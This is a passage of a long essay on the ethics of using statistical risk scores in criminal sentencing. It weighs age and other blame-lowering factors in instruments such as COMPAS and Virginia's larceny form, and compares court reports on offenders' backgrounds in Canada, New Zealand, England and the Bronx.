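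A supporter of the respect claim could also treat the detention of dangerous offenders as something other than punishment. The state quarantines people with infectious diseases without blaming them, and owes them decent conditions and release as soon as the danger has passed. It could detain dangerous offenders on similar terms without claiming that they deserved it. This argument allows prevention in extreme cases but does not extend to ordinary sentencing, because a judge who gives the young man a prison term for larceny is plainly punishing him.

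### The case for using the forecast

Defenders of scores reply that other principles matter besides respect for the individual. Chiao argues that the intuition against judging people by statistics competes with equally deep legal demands for accurate decisions and consistent treatment of similar cases. Accuracy always counts as a reason, even when other values outweigh it in a particular case.

Chiao also notes that some legal questions are themselves about probability. At a bail hearing, the issue is whether the arrestee is more likely than usual to flee or commit a crime, and a group rate bears directly on that. The same is true when a judge has to estimate risk at sentencing. But greater accuracy plainly makes a court's verdicts better because a guilty verdict, unlike a sentence, is true or false. A more accurate forecast makes for a better sentence only if the forecast should influence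 the sentence, which the respect claim denies.

According to the argument from consistency, judges must compare cases to treat like cases alike, and every comparison emphasises some features and ignores others. Lawyers do this whenever they argue about which precedent a case most resembles. Chiao is right that such generalising is part of the rule of law and no threat to it. But consistency doesn't determine which features judges should compare. Whether the young man and the man of 45 are alike depends on whether age matters, and a court could consistently take age into account or consistently ignore it.

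Bracanović extends Chiao's argument using Peter Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal weight, no matter whose they are. The test case is a fictional prisoner, Mr Blue, who was convicted of armed robbery and is refused parole on an algorithm's recommendation. His lawyers object that he will certainly suffer in prison, while the harm he might do outside is only a possibility. Bracanović answers that a utilitarian has to count probable harms as well as certain ones, and that the people Mr Blue might rob have interests too. An algorithm that is as accurate as a parole board saves the board's time, and a more accurate one also prevents harm.

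Bracanović distinguishes estimating risk from deciding guilt. In 2009, DNA from a jewellery robbery in Berlin matched both of two identical twins, Hassan and Abbas O. At least one of them had almost certainly been there, but investigators couldn't tell which, and neither was convicted. Courts rightly insist on individual proof of what someone did. But if the twins had been convicted and had later applied for parole, Bracanović argues, a statistical estimate of their risk would have been appropriate, because all risk estimates are statistical.

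The argument is weakest where it discounts Mr Blue's own interests. Bracanović says that a fair conviction may reduce their weight, and compares this with Singer's example of two earthquake victims, in which a doctor gives both available doses of morphine to the one in greater pain. But the doctor does so because that victim's need is greater, whereas a conviction doesn't make Mr Blue want his freedom any less. To give his interest in freedom less weight, Bracanović has to assume that Mr Blue forfeited something by his crime, and that assumption is about desert or lost status, not the size of his interests.

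Without the discount, the calculation is much closer. If Virginia imprisoned 100 property offenders with higher-risk scores, about 62 would not have been reconvicted of a felony within three years. Their loss of liberty must be weighed in full against whatever the other 38 would have stolen. The public's interest might still outweigh that loss if the crime to be prevented were armed robbery, but it is far from obvious that it would for the theft of power tools.

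People who make the respect claim will object to weighing the young man's interests against those of potential victims. They hold that his claim not to be punished for other people's thefts doesn't weaken as the number of potential victims grows, just as a court may not convict an innocent man because his conviction would deter many crimes. Bracanović's argument will persuade people who already think punishment should balance interests, and it shows everyone else that respecting the young man's claim would mean more victims.

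### A score that cannot fall

Suppose an appeal court finds a mistake in the young man's sentencing and orders a new hearing three years later. In the meantime he has kept the warehouse job, become a supervisor and paid the builder for the tools. The larceny form still gives him the same total, because all five factors are static, including age, which the form counts from the time of the offence. He is in much the same position as Jason Pepper, the drug offender whose recovery the Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider.

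Under Eidelson's character condition, the convicted man has a strong complaint if the judge simply imposes the first sentence again. His three years of lawful work are excellent evidence of how he has used his autonomy, and his lawyer can prove the work with a few documents. Duff's argument also supports him. If a man can make himself dangerous by his own conduct, it would be strange if he could never make himself trustworthy again in the same way.

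Jorgensen's control condition is harder to apply, because the result depends on when the person must have had control. The young man could once have avoided his first conviction, but he can't change it now. If past control is enough, the state may hold the conviction against him for the rest of his life, because it gave him fair warning. If he must have control now, the formula can use only factors he can still change. The second reading fits better with the idea that people should be able to avoid a high score through their actions, but it would exclude criminal record, which nearly every instrument uses.

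Adding dynamic factors such as employment would let his score fall. But Jorgensen reports that existing tools with only static factors predict better than those that include dynamic ones, although one study found that dynamic factors helped predict which probationers would be sent back to prison for drug use. A developer interested only in accuracy might therefore leave out his recovery. Rewarding employment could also be unfair to people with worse luck. Another man might have spent the same three years obeying the law and looking for work without finding any, and the formula would treat him as if he had not changed.

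The respect claim gives a reason, independent of prediction, to count both men's efforts. The law required them to stop stealing, and they stopped. A judge who ignores this treats their obedience as if it made no difference, even if the forecast for men with their records remains correct.

### The same forecast without a formula

Now suppose there is no form. An experienced judge notes the young man's age and his earlier conviction, thinks he will probably steal again, and sends him to prison for that reason. She has used much the same facts as the larceny form and reached the same conclusion.

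The respect objection applies equally to a judge's own forecast and to a printed score, as Harcourt accepts. Banning risk scores while letting judges estimate danger themselves would not answer the objections of Dworkin, Duff or Sabera. People who object only to the formula need a different argument, perhaps that a convicted person can argue with a judge but not with a table of points. That argument belongs to the hearing claim.

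The judge may well do worse than the form by Jorgensen's conditions. She relies on the defendant's age, as the form does, but he can't find out how much it counted, and the next judge may count it differently. His clothes or accent might also influence her without her knowing it. But she can consider facts that the form leaves out, including his job and his daughter. Whether that makes her more respectful under Eidelson's conditions depends on whether she asks about them.

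Giving the judge the score does not automatically combine its strengths with those of her own forecast. Jorgensen warns against the most natural instruction, which is to treat a high score as sufficient but not necessary for a harsh decision. The judge could then imprison the young man because of her own forecast even if his score was low, or because of a high score even if she would otherwise have sent him home. He would be exposed to the errors of both, and the sentence would look more objective than it was.

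## Facts that lower blame but raise the risk score

The man who stole the power tools was 22 at the time. Virginia's larceny form adds points for his age because young thieves reoffend more often than older ones. A judge deciding how much blame he deserves might treat his youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. This version of the omission claim is different because the formula includes his age but leaves out its bearing on blame, and so counts it in the opposite direction from such a judge.

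That can be harder to correct than an omission. A judge who hears about the warehouse job can weigh it alongside the score, but to adjust for his age, she has to know that the score already includes it and roughly how much it added.

### Youth, abuse, illness and addiction

Young people tend to be more impulsive than older people, less wary of risk and more easily influenced by friends. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) explains that these traits lessen a young offender's blame but also make another crime more likely. The Supreme Court relied on the reduced blame in *Miller*, which covers only people under 18, but some states have lenient rules for offenders up to a higher age, such as 21 or 25. Judges have no settled practice on how age should affect a sentence. Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn reviewed about 60 studies of age and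 sentence length, of which 40 percent found longer sentences for older offenders and 57 percent found longer sentences for younger ones.

Childhood abuse or neglect raises a similar conflict. Nobody chooses such a childhood, and a court may think it left the defendant with less chance of learning to obey the law. But a formula would treat it as a reason to expect more crime. *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* (Monahan, 2006) cites research in which 18 percent of people who were abused or neglected as children were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with 14 percent of others. For adult arrests of any kind, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

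Mental illness can reduce a person's control over what he does, so courts often treat it as mitigation. The evidence that it raises risk is weaker than many people suppose. A study summarised in the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Literature on Risk Assessment* found that severe mental illness alone did not predict violence. The factors that did included past violence, physical abuse, drug or alcohol abuse and unemployment, and most of the predictors were more common among people with severe mental illness. A formula that gave points for a diagnosis might therefore be counting these other factors indirectly.

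Addiction is the most disputed case. A craving may make a theft harder to resist, but using illegal drugs is also a crime. Mark Moore, whom Monahan quotes, lists illegal drug use among the things people generally think offenders can control. A judge who agreed would see no conflict, because the drug use would raise both the defendant's blame and risk.

### *Penry v. Lynaugh*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989) shows what can happen when sentencers ask only whether a fact that lowers blame also makes someone dangerous. In October 1979, Johnny Paul Penry, who was 22 and on parole after a rape conviction, raped Pamela Carpenter in her home in Texas and stabbed her to death. A psychologist measured his IQ at 54 and put his mental age at about six and a half. His sister testified that their mother had often beaten him over the head with a belt.

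Texas jurors decided between death and life imprisonment by answering three questions: whether the defendant had killed deliberately, whether he would probably commit more violence, and, if the victim had provoked him, whether his response was unreasonable. A unanimous yes to all three meant death. Penry's lawyers could describe his disability and his childhood, but none of the questions was about whether these made him less to blame. The evidence hurt him on the second question, because psychiatrists on both sides thought he was unable to learn from experience. The jury answered yes to all three.

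The Supreme Court called the evidence "a two-edged sword" and ordered a new sentencing. It had upheld the same Texas law in *Jurek* on the understanding that jurors could consider mitigating evidence. Penry's jurors heard such evidence, but the questions they had to answer gave them no way to act on it. Five justices held that the Constitution required giving them a way to do so.

*Penry* does not make Virginia's larceny form unlawful, because it is a death penalty case and a Virginia judge who thinks the young man's age lessens his blame can give him probation whatever his total. But a judge who followed the form automatically would be in much the same position as Penry's jurors, able to count the young man's age only against him.

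Youth also differs from Penry's disability because people grow out of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Collins* (1993) quotes an appeals court's view that the Texas question about future violence gave jurors enough room to consider a defendant's youth. That is plausible for a question with no time limit, since a juror might expect a young man to calm down eventually, but much less so for a form that predicts reconviction within three years, when he will still be only 25.

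### How much of a score is age

COMPAS, the instrument in *Loomis*, has a secret formula. Its developer, now called Equivant, admits that age "carries a lot of weight" in the score for violent reoffending but doesn't disclose how much. Stevenson and Slobogin worked backwards from the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. They tested how well seven factors predicted the score, rather than reoffending. The factors were age, current charge, juvenile record, number of earlier arrests, earlier imprisonment, gender and race.

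Their measure is a version of R², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is one defendant's score, *ŝ*ᵢ is the model's guess at it, and *s̄* is the average score of all the defendants. In the model that uses only age, the guess is the average score of everyone that age. If these guesses were no better than guessing the overall average every time, R² would be 0, and if they were always right it would be 1. (Stevenson and Slobogin also adjust the figure for the number of variables in the model.)

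| Factors in the model | Variation in the violence score explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge and all criminal history | About 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of earlier arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors | 72% |

Age explained a further 48 percent of the variation when added to a model that already had the other six factors. None of the other factors added more than 5 percent in the same test. Age mattered less in the COMPAS score for general reoffending, where it explained 27 percent by itself.

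The 57 percent figure describes differences between defendants, not the share of any one person's score that comes from age. It also depends on who is in the sample. These defendants averaged only 2.4 earlier arrests, and 7 percent had been to prison in Florida. In a group with longer and more varied records, criminal history would probably explain more of the difference in scores. Age may also be a proxy for facts missing from the data, such as unemployment. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little difference in practice, since young people get higher scores either way.

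Their finding that the average score at 18 is twice the average at 40 is weaker than it sounds. The raw scores were negative, so they added five points to each to make them positive. Adding ten would have left the gap the same but made the average at 18 much less than twice the average at 40.

Virginia publishes its scoring forms, so the weight given to age can be read directly. On the 2017 form for larceny and fraud, an 18-year-old got 21 more points than a 50-year-old, while three or more earlier felony convictions added 15. A teenager with no record could therefore start with more points than a 50-year-old man with three felony convictions, though the man would probably get some further points for having been in prison. Some instruments, including the LSI-R, don't ask for the offender's age, although the LSI-R has items such as employment that probably vary with it.

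### What a judge sees in the total

Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants who might get the same COMPAS violence score. James is 18, faces a charge of marijuana possession with another pending, and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. Carl's score is high mainly because of what he has done, and James's is high mainly because he is 18. If the judge sees only "high risk of violence" in both files, she may treat it as a judgment of each man's character, which would be reasonable for Carl but unfair to James.

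They accept that a court may treat youth as lowering blame and raising risk, because blame and risk are separate questions. They object to a court treating youth as both lowering and raising blame. Florida's supreme court corrected a mistake of this kind in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial judge had accepted that a murderer's serious mental illness was mitigating, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was gruesome. The supreme court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness resulted from the illness.

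The young man's judge could make the same mistake. Suppose she is considering probation, partly because he is only 22. Partly for the same reason, the form puts him in the higher-risk group and recommends no alternative to prison. If she sends him to prison because "higher-risk" makes him sound like a hardened thief, she is blaming him for being young. She could instead decide to imprison him to keep him from stealing during his early twenties. That would put prevention ahead of blame, and she could defend the choice in open court.

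Stevenson and Slobogin's article includes no experiment showing that judges reason this way. Its evidence is indirect and consists of court opinions that conflate danger with character and a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their state's instrument. Judges might also sense the problem without knowing how much weight the instrument gives each factor. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often treated young defendants more leniently than the form recommended.

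Stevenson and Slobogin propose a simple remedy in which officials would tell the judge which three factors contributed most to each defendant's score. James's file would list his age first, so the judge would not count it against him unknowingly. But a judge who knows exactly how much age added to the score still has to decide whether it should count.

### Counting only past crimes

Monahan sorts the factors that can predict violence into four kinds: what a person is (such as young or male), what a person has (such as a mental disorder), what a person has done, and what others have done to that person. He argues that courts should use only past crimes to predict risk at sentencing, because blame depends on what people do. Civil commitment, which confines some mentally ill people to hospital, has nothing to do with blame, so there he would allow any valid predictor except race or ethnicity.

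Applying this rule to the larceny form would remove age and gender and leave the three questions about criminal record and legal restraint. The young man and the man of 45 with the same record would then get the same total, and the judge could treat youth purely as mitigation. But the form would be less accurate. If older thieves reoffend less, it would overstate the older man's risk and understate the younger man's.

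The rule also would not keep the excluded facts out entirely. By Monahan's own figures, people who were abused as children are more likely to have arrest records, so a bad childhood can still raise the score through the record it helped to produce. And he assumes that an earlier crime makes a person more blameworthy for a later one. That view is common, but the young man has already served his sentence for his first theft, and someone could reasonably think he deserves no more punishment for the second than a first offender would.

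### Risk within the limits of desert

Limiting retributivism, the legal scholar Norval Morris's term, would keep age in the forecast but use the forecast only to choose among sentences that desert allows. In *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment*, Reitz and Klingele (2019) describe how the revised Model Penal Code, whose drafting they led, adopts this structure. They avoid Morris's term because many people now associate "retribution" with vengeance.

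Under the code, a sentence must fall within a range proportionate to the gravity of the offence, the harm to victims and the offender's blameworthiness. Inside that range, judges may pursue aims such as rehabilitation and incapacitation when they have a realistic prospect of achieving them. A judge's hunch that someone is dangerous is not enough to justify a longer prison term. The sentence must also be no harsher than its purposes require.

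This protects the young man from a sentence that only a forecast could justify. It doesn't protect him from serving longer than someone who is more to blame. Suppose the judge thinks that his youth lowers both ends of the range he deserves, and then uses the score to choose within it. The figures are invented:

| | Deserved range | Risk score | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 22 | 2 to 10 months | Higher | 10 months |
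| Man of 45 | 4 to 12 months | Lower | 4 months |

Both sentences are within the limits, but the man who deserves less punishment serves two and a half times as long. His age is the reason for both his lower range and his longer sentence. This can happen because the two ranges overlap, as they will whenever a mitigating fact reduces blame only moderately. A judge could prevent it by ignoring the points for age when she chooses a sentence within the range. She would then be following Monahan's rule for age and would lose some predictive accuracy.

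Frase (2005), in *Punishment Purposes*, considers two first offenders who commit the same crime, one of whom is remorseful, has strong family ties and poses little risk. Giving the low-risk offender probation and the other prison saves money and protects the public, but it treats equally culpable people differently. Frase would manage such conflicts with a hybrid system rather than a single theory of punishment. That approach is sensible when offenders are equally to blame, but it is harder to accept when the less blameworthy person gets the longer sentence.

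### Leniency for low-risk offenders

The Model Penal Code has a provision on using risk scores to find unusually low-risk offenders (section 6B.09 in the 2017 draft, 9.08 in the final text). It lets judges sentence these offenders to less than the mandatory minimum prison term they would otherwise have to impose. Reitz and Klingele want legislatures to abolish all mandatory minimums, but they don't expect most states to do so for decades, and they regard this provision as one of several partial remedies.

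Leniency for a low score clearly benefits an offender who would otherwise serve a needless mandatory term, and refusing it to him would not help a young offender. But youth makes an unusually low score harder to get, so this leniency will tend to go to older offenders. The code also lets the trial judge depart from a mandatory penalty in extraordinary cases, and lets an appeals court use its own judgement to reduce a disproportionately severe sentence. A young offender could seek either, but he would have to persuade a court that his case deserved it, whereas the older offender would already have a score in his favour.

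Treating some offenders leniently means treating the rest more severely by comparison. Whether that harms them depends on what would have happened without the form. If Virginia would otherwise have recommended prison for every thief on the worksheet, sparing the man of 45 leaves the young man no worse off. But sparing low-risk people frees prison space, which can make it easier for a state to keep imprisoning everyone else. Virginia's legislature asked for the instrument partly to make room in prison for violent offenders serving longer terms. When a form recommends alternatives to prison in about half of cases, as Virginia's did in fiscal year 2025, it is misleading to describe probation as an exception to the ordinary sentence.

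The criminologist Michael Tonry argues that lawmakers are morally accountable for the racial disparities they could have foreseen when they passed a sentencing law, an argument Reitz and Klingele credit with inspiring part of the code. If he is right, it is hard to excuse a legislature that adopts a leniency form knowing that young offenders will seldom qualify. The code already asks sentencing commissions to project the effects of new laws by race, ethnicity and gender, and they could do the same by age. Tonry also concludes that people tend to come out of prison more likely to reoffend than if they had received a lesser punishment. If so, denying young offenders leniency because of their risk may increase that risk.

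Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, rejects using these scores at sentencing more generally. Social scientists developed most of the instruments to help correctional authorities manage and rehabilitate people already sentenced. Collins compares using them to set the punishment with prescribing a drug "off-label", for a condition it was not approved to treat. The developers of the LSI-R said that it was not meant to help in "establishing the just penalty". The change of purpose matters especially for facts that lower blame. Points for a man's addiction can get him a place in treatment when a prison service uses the score, but a longer term when a judge uses it to choose his sentence.

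Collins's complaint about origins doesn't apply to Virginia's form, which the state's commission built for sentencing, but the other criticisms do. Such instruments define risk broadly, so another theft of tools counts as much as a robbery on Virginia's form. They also measure risk partly by characteristics that are nobody's fault. Collins warns that courts may therefore imprison people who pose no real danger to the public.

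### Slobogin's scheme

Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, answers the first of those criticisms by considering only the risk of violent crime. Desert would still set the sentencing range, but a parole board would decide when within that range to release the offender, and would have to release him at the low end unless a risk instrument showed that this risk was high. Slobogin expects this to shrink the prison population considerably. He cites an audit of prisoners in three states, which estimated that about half would be released if danger were the only reason to hold them.

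On the invented figures, the young man would go home after two months unless he scored high for violence, rather than serving ten months because he was likely to steal again. But youth may count most in violence scores, as it did in COMPAS, and a teenager like James could serve his full range without ever having hurt anyone. Slobogin's work with Stevenson implies that the board should at least know when a score depends mostly on age. But Slobogin also favours a presumption that officials follow the instrument's results, so it is less clear what the board could do with that knowledge.

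Reitz and Klingele distrust parole boards, and their code would abolish the boards' power to decide when prisoners leave. A Pennsylvania judge told them about sentencing a man to between five and ten years, expecting him to serve about five. Five years later, the board was holding prisoners much longer, and the man was likely to serve closer to ten. Slobogin's rule of release at the low end would limit such increases in time served, but only for people the instrument does not rate as high risk.

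Deciding later has one advantage for young offenders serving long terms. COMPAS uses a person's age at the time of the assessment, so a man who went to prison at 22 could have a lower score at 30 just because he is older. Virginia's larceny form would still score him as a 22-year-old.

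## Personal history in court: reports, mitigation and their effects

Extra questions on the larceny form could cover more of the young man's life, but a list of answers leaves out the order of events. Suppose the form recorded that he had lost a job, drunk heavily, stolen the tools, found other work and become a father. Those answers would be the same whether he lost the job, started drinking and then stole, or lost the job because he was already drinking and stealing. In the first case, the theft looks like part of a bad year that is now over. In the second, his new job looks less secure.

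A story can also include motives. A man who stole the tools to pay an urgent debt may deserve less blame than one who stole them for excitement, and each would need something different to change before he stopped stealing. A story can include other people, too. *Gladue Report Disbursement* (2019), an evaluation by British Columbia's legal aid body, the Legal Services Society, describes a Manitoba judge who found a pre-sentence report inadequate in 2012 because it concentrated on the offender's behaviour. The judge wanted to know about the family's addictions and its time in residential schools, the boarding schools where Canada separated Indigenous children from their parents.

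### Turning points

Criminologists call the course of a person's offending a trajectory, and an event that changes it a turning point. The best-known research is by Robert Sampson and John Laub, who followed up a study of 500 delinquent boys that other researchers had begun in Massachusetts around 1940. They collected criminal records up to age 70 and interviewed 52 of the men. Nearly all had eventually stopped offending, but facts about their childhoods predicted poorly when they would stop. Marriage, steady work and military service often accompanied the change. In a 2006 analysis with Christopher Wimer, Sampson and Laub compared each man with himself at different times and found that a man's odds of committing a crime were about 35 percent lower when he was married.

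That comparison rules out fixed differences between men who marry and men who don't. It is less able to rule out the possibility that a man marries because he has already begun to settle down. In 2014, Torbjørn Skardhamar and Jukka Savolainen examined the same problem for employment, using records of 783 repeat offenders in Norway who had found steady jobs. Most had stopped offending before the job began, and starting work brought no further drop. Fewer than 2 percent fitted the pattern in which the change followed the job.

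For a judge who only wants to predict whether the young man will steal again, the job is nearly as useful if it is a sign that he has changed as if it caused the change. Two months in a warehouse is a weak sign, though, because many people who steal again presumably also hold a job for that long. The difference between a sign and a cause matters more for Starr's concern about how prison itself would change his risk. Losing the job would raise that risk more if work keeps him from stealing than if he found work because he had already decided to stop.

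In *Making Good* (2001), Shadd Maruna compared the life stories of people in Liverpool who had given up crime with those of people from similar backgrounds who had not. Those still offending tended to think that circumstances had already decided their lives. Those who had stopped described a decent self that had been there all along, and often a way of putting a bad past to use, such as helping younger offenders. Many of them blamed circumstances for their crimes while taking credit for their recovery, so a judge who expects complete contrition could misread someone who is giving up crime. But Maruna heard these accounts after the change had begun, so their hopeful stories may partly be a result of it.

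This research is better at explaining how people stop offending than at predicting who will stop. Sampson and Laub doubted that anyone could identify lifelong offenders in advance, and their doubt should caution judges as much as the designers of formulas.

### Who investigates a life

A probation officer may have many pre-sentence reports to write. American defence teams in death penalty cases, where the sentencer must be free to hear any mitigating evidence, investigate a defendant's history much more thoroughly. The American Bar Association's guidelines call for a mitigation specialist on each team, who interviews relatives and teachers and collects school, medical and court records. In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the lawyers had looked at little more than a pre-sentence report and some social services records, and so never learned how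 badly their client's mother and foster parents had abused him.

Sentencers may give little weight to the findings of even a thorough investigation. *Mitigation versus individualism* (2014), a study of eight capital sentencing opinions by Delaware judges, found that the judges typically dismissed evidence about the defendant's circumstances and concentrated on his culpability. Eight opinions from one small state can't establish how judges generally behave, but they raise the possibility that a judge can receive a complete life history and still think about the case much as before.

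Canada has gone furthest in applying the idea to ordinary crimes. After the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *R. v. Gladue*, Indigenous organisations began to write reports connecting an offender's life with their community's history and suggesting alternatives to prison. A Gladue report takes six to eight weeks on average, because the writer interviews the offender, relatives and community members. The Legal Services Society of BC examined 30 reports and found that 73% described physical violence and neglect in childhood, and two-thirds traced a direct connection to residential schools, sometimes through parents or grandparents.

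Many of these facts would also raise a risk score, so it matters how a report presents them. *Informing the Court* contrasts Gladue reports with ordinary Canadian pre-sentence reports, which now put more emphasis on risk. Saskatchewan has tried to keep Gladue information separate from risk scores. Its probation officers include Gladue information in every pre-sentence report on an Indigenous offender. Since 2021, according to the Department of Justice Canada, they have put the risk scores in an appendix, so a judge reads about the offender's life first.

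Courts in Nova Scotia pioneered a similar report for Black offenders, the Impact of Race and Culture Assessment. Ontario's Court of Appeal considered such evidence in *R. v. Morris* (2021) and held that an offender's experience of anti-Black racism can reduce their blame if it has some connection with the crime, but does not make the crime less serious.

### Research on groups as mitigation

Lawyers in Australia use research about other people to argue for lighter sentences. The High Court confirmed in *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013) that judges should take account of a deprived background, provided the defence can point to material that establishes it. A defendant can fairly easily prove that his father went to prison, but it is harder to explain what that does to a child, and few defendants can afford an expert. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Bugmy Bar Book*, launched in November 2019, is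 a free collection of research summaries on such experiences, which lawyers can cite in court. It started in New South Wales, and lawyers in Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory now use it too.

The research cannot replace evidence about the offender. *Sentencing and disadvantage* explains that once the defence has established that the offender's parent was in prison, a Bar Book chapter on parental imprisonment can inform the court about the likely effects. In Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin's terms, the Bar Book supplies only framework evidence.

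Anyone who holds that courts can infer nothing about an individual from group data should object to the Bar Book as well as to risk scores. A judge who reads that children of prisoners often struggle, and infers that this man did, is reasoning from a reference class. Supporters of the Bar Book can fairly answer that the research helps a court understand a past that the defendant can describe and the prosecutor can question. But that answer gives up the claim that group data can't support inferences about individuals, and leaves only an objection to particular uses of the data, such as adding to a punishment.

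### New Zealand's cultural reports

Section 27 of New Zealand's Sentencing Act 2002 lets an offender ask the court to hear someone speak about the offender's personal, family and cultural background. Parliament had in mind someone such as a relative speaking at the hearing, but most of the information came to be provided in written reports by paid writers who had not previously known the offender. Legal aid and the public defender's office paid for nine of these reports in 2017 and 2,429 in 2022, when the total cost reached NZ$6.45 million, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023).

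A new government promised to stop paying for the reports. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, complained of a "cottage industry" that cost taxpayers millions and shortened sentences, as RNZ's *Axeing of cultural reports funding will hurt poorer sections of society* (2024) reported. Parliament passed the change under urgency, and legal aid funding ended on March 21, 2024. Section 27 remains in force, so an offender can still pay for a report or bring a relative to court. But the change went further than restoring Parliament's original idea, because legal aid no longer covers a relative's travel to the hearing either, as Radich notes in *Section 27 Reports*.

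Lawyers who spoke to Radich in June 2025 described mixed results. Kingi Snelgar said that counsel now had to gather the evidence themselves, and that some judges were reluctant to hear it unless it came from an independent writer. Karl Trotter thought many of the old reports had been poor. He said they contained little more than the offender's own account, and some seemed to have been copied from reports on other clients.

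### The dispute in England and Wales

In England and Wales, politicians and the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for courts, disagreed over who should get a report. The council's revised guideline, due to take effect on April 1, 2025, listed groups for whom courts would normally consider a pre-sentence report necessary, including people facing a first prison sentence, women, adults aged 18 to 25, and members of ethnic, cultural or faith minorities. Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, asked the council to remove the list. It declined, then put the guideline on hold when she announced legislation.

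The *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* became law in June 2025. It prevents sentencing guidelines from tying the need for a report to an offender's personal characteristics. Mahmood argued that nobody should be treated differently because of skin colour or religion. The UK government said courts could still request reports case by case, for instance on a pregnant woman or a young person. *A step backward*, a response from the charity Working Chance, warned that sentencing would become detached from individuals' circumstances.

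Both sides could say they were defending equal treatment, but the list was an odd way to achieve it. A court would have ordered a report on an offender because of his ethnic group, before knowing much else about him. This differs from adding points to his risk score for his group, because the report would have given the court more information about him rather than a conclusion. Offenders outside the listed groups had a better complaint, since they might have needed a report just as much. Ordering a report for everyone who faces prison would answer that complaint, but probation officers would need the time to write them.

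The dispute also changed who controls the guidelines. Under section 20 of the Sentencing Act 2026, the council needs approval from both the Lord Chancellor, who is also the justice secretary, and the head of the judiciary before it issues or amends a guideline. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised this as a threat to the council's independence.

Another part of the 2026 Act may do more for someone like the young man. According to the Sentencing Council, courts can now defer sentencing for up to 12 months, twice the previous limit, if the conviction came on or after March 22, 2026. A judge who doubts that two months of warehouse work means much could defer sentencing to see whether the young man keeps the job.

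### Whether reports change sentences

Several studies have examined whether this information affects the sentence. The Legal Services Society of BC matched each of 42 clients who had Gladue reports from the first months of its programme to an Indigenous client who had no report. The evaluators looked for pairs with similar offences, ages, incomes and court locations, among other things.

| | With a Gladue report | Without one |
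|---|---|---|
| Clients | 42 | 42 |
| Sent to jail | 23 | 32 |
| Median sentence | 18 days | 45 days |
| Average sentence | 237 days | 110 days |
| Longest sentence | 1,825 days | 730 days |

Fewer clients with reports went to jail, though with only 42 pairs a gap of nine is close to what chance could produce. The averages are more troubling because they were higher for clients with reports. The evaluators attribute this to one very long sentence and prefer the median, but without that sentence the average would still be about 198 days, well above the 110 days for clients without reports. Perhaps lawyers asked for reports in more serious cases and the matching did not fully correct for this. If so, the comparison may understate how much the reports helped.

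For 38 clients, the evaluators also compared the sentence in the case with a Gladue report to an earlier sentence for a similar offence. Of the 17 who had committed the same offence both times, 13 got a shorter sentence with the report, even though courts usually punish a repeat offence more heavily. But the median sentence across all 38 clients was 300 days both times, and the evaluators concluded that they had not shown a causal link.

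The Department of Justice Canada reviewed 530 cases from a public legal database and found that courts reduced or varied the outcome in 23 percent of those where they applied the Gladue principles, including some changes to bail and parole conditions. The review had no comparison group, so it doesn't settle how much the principles affect outcomes. Nearly a fifth of its cases were appeals, so they are not typical of a busy sentencing court. The review does show that the principles can matter even after a serious offence. Canadian Lawyer's *BC Court of Appeal applies Gladue, replaces 21 months in jail* describes a man whose punch fractured the victim's skull and caused severe brain injury. The appeal court replaced his jail term with a two-year conditional sentence, served in the community.

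In New Zealand, officials read judges' sentencing remarks in 185 cases with section 27 reports and estimated that the reports led to an average discount of 10 percent. When a judge gave one discount for several reasons, such as background, youth and remorse, the officials divided it equally among them. They also could not tell what the judge would have done if a lawyer had presented the same facts. Even a 10 percent discount can change the kind of punishment. New Zealand courts can impose home detention in place of a prison term of up to two years, so taking 10 percent off a 26-month term would bring it under that limit and could keep someone out of prison.

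The best evidence comes from the Bronx in New York City, where *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton, 2018) compared two organisations that represent poor defendants in the same courts. The Bronx Defenders practises holistic defence, in which lawyers work with social workers and other specialists on the client's wider problems as well as the charge. The Legal Aid Society used a more traditional model. The court shift when a case arrived largely determined which organisation took it, so the two groups of clients should have been alike in other ways. The data covered more than half a million cases.

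Holistic defence made no difference to conviction rates, but it reduced the chance of a custodial sentence by 16 percent and the expected sentence length by 24 percent, which came to nearly 1.1 million fewer days in custody over ten years. It also made no difference to clients' further contact with the criminal justice system a year or more after their first court appearance. The shorter sentences therefore led to no measurable increase in later offending, though some supporters had hoped holistic defence would reduce it.

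The study can't isolate the effect of telling a client's story. A social worker may explain a man's life to the judge but also find him a place in treatment, and the team may help him keep his home. Any of these could lead to a lighter sentence. Anderson and colleagues did establish that the quality of a poor defendant's representation can greatly change the punishment even when the verdict stays the same.

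### Reports that tidy the case

A report can affect a case without helping the judge understand the defendant better. Tata (2019), in *Humanising Punishment?*, argues that describing an offender as a whole person also helps courts to process guilty pleas quickly and with a clear conscience. He draws on a four-year Scottish study of 22 report writers, 26 judges and 11 defence lawyers. In some cases, a researcher wrote a "shadow" report from the same information, then discussed the differences with the original writer to find out what the original report was meant to convey.

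One of the offenders, whom Tata calls Carrie Villiers, had pleaded guilty to assaulting a police officer by biting him, among other things. She told the report writer that she had not bitten him and had pleaded guilty because she "just wanted to get it out of the way". In the report, the writer said that Villiers did not remember the assault. The writer did mention Villiers's head injury, hoping that the defence lawyer would look into how the police had treated her. But a judge would not have learned from the report that Villiers denied the offence, or why she had pleaded guilty.

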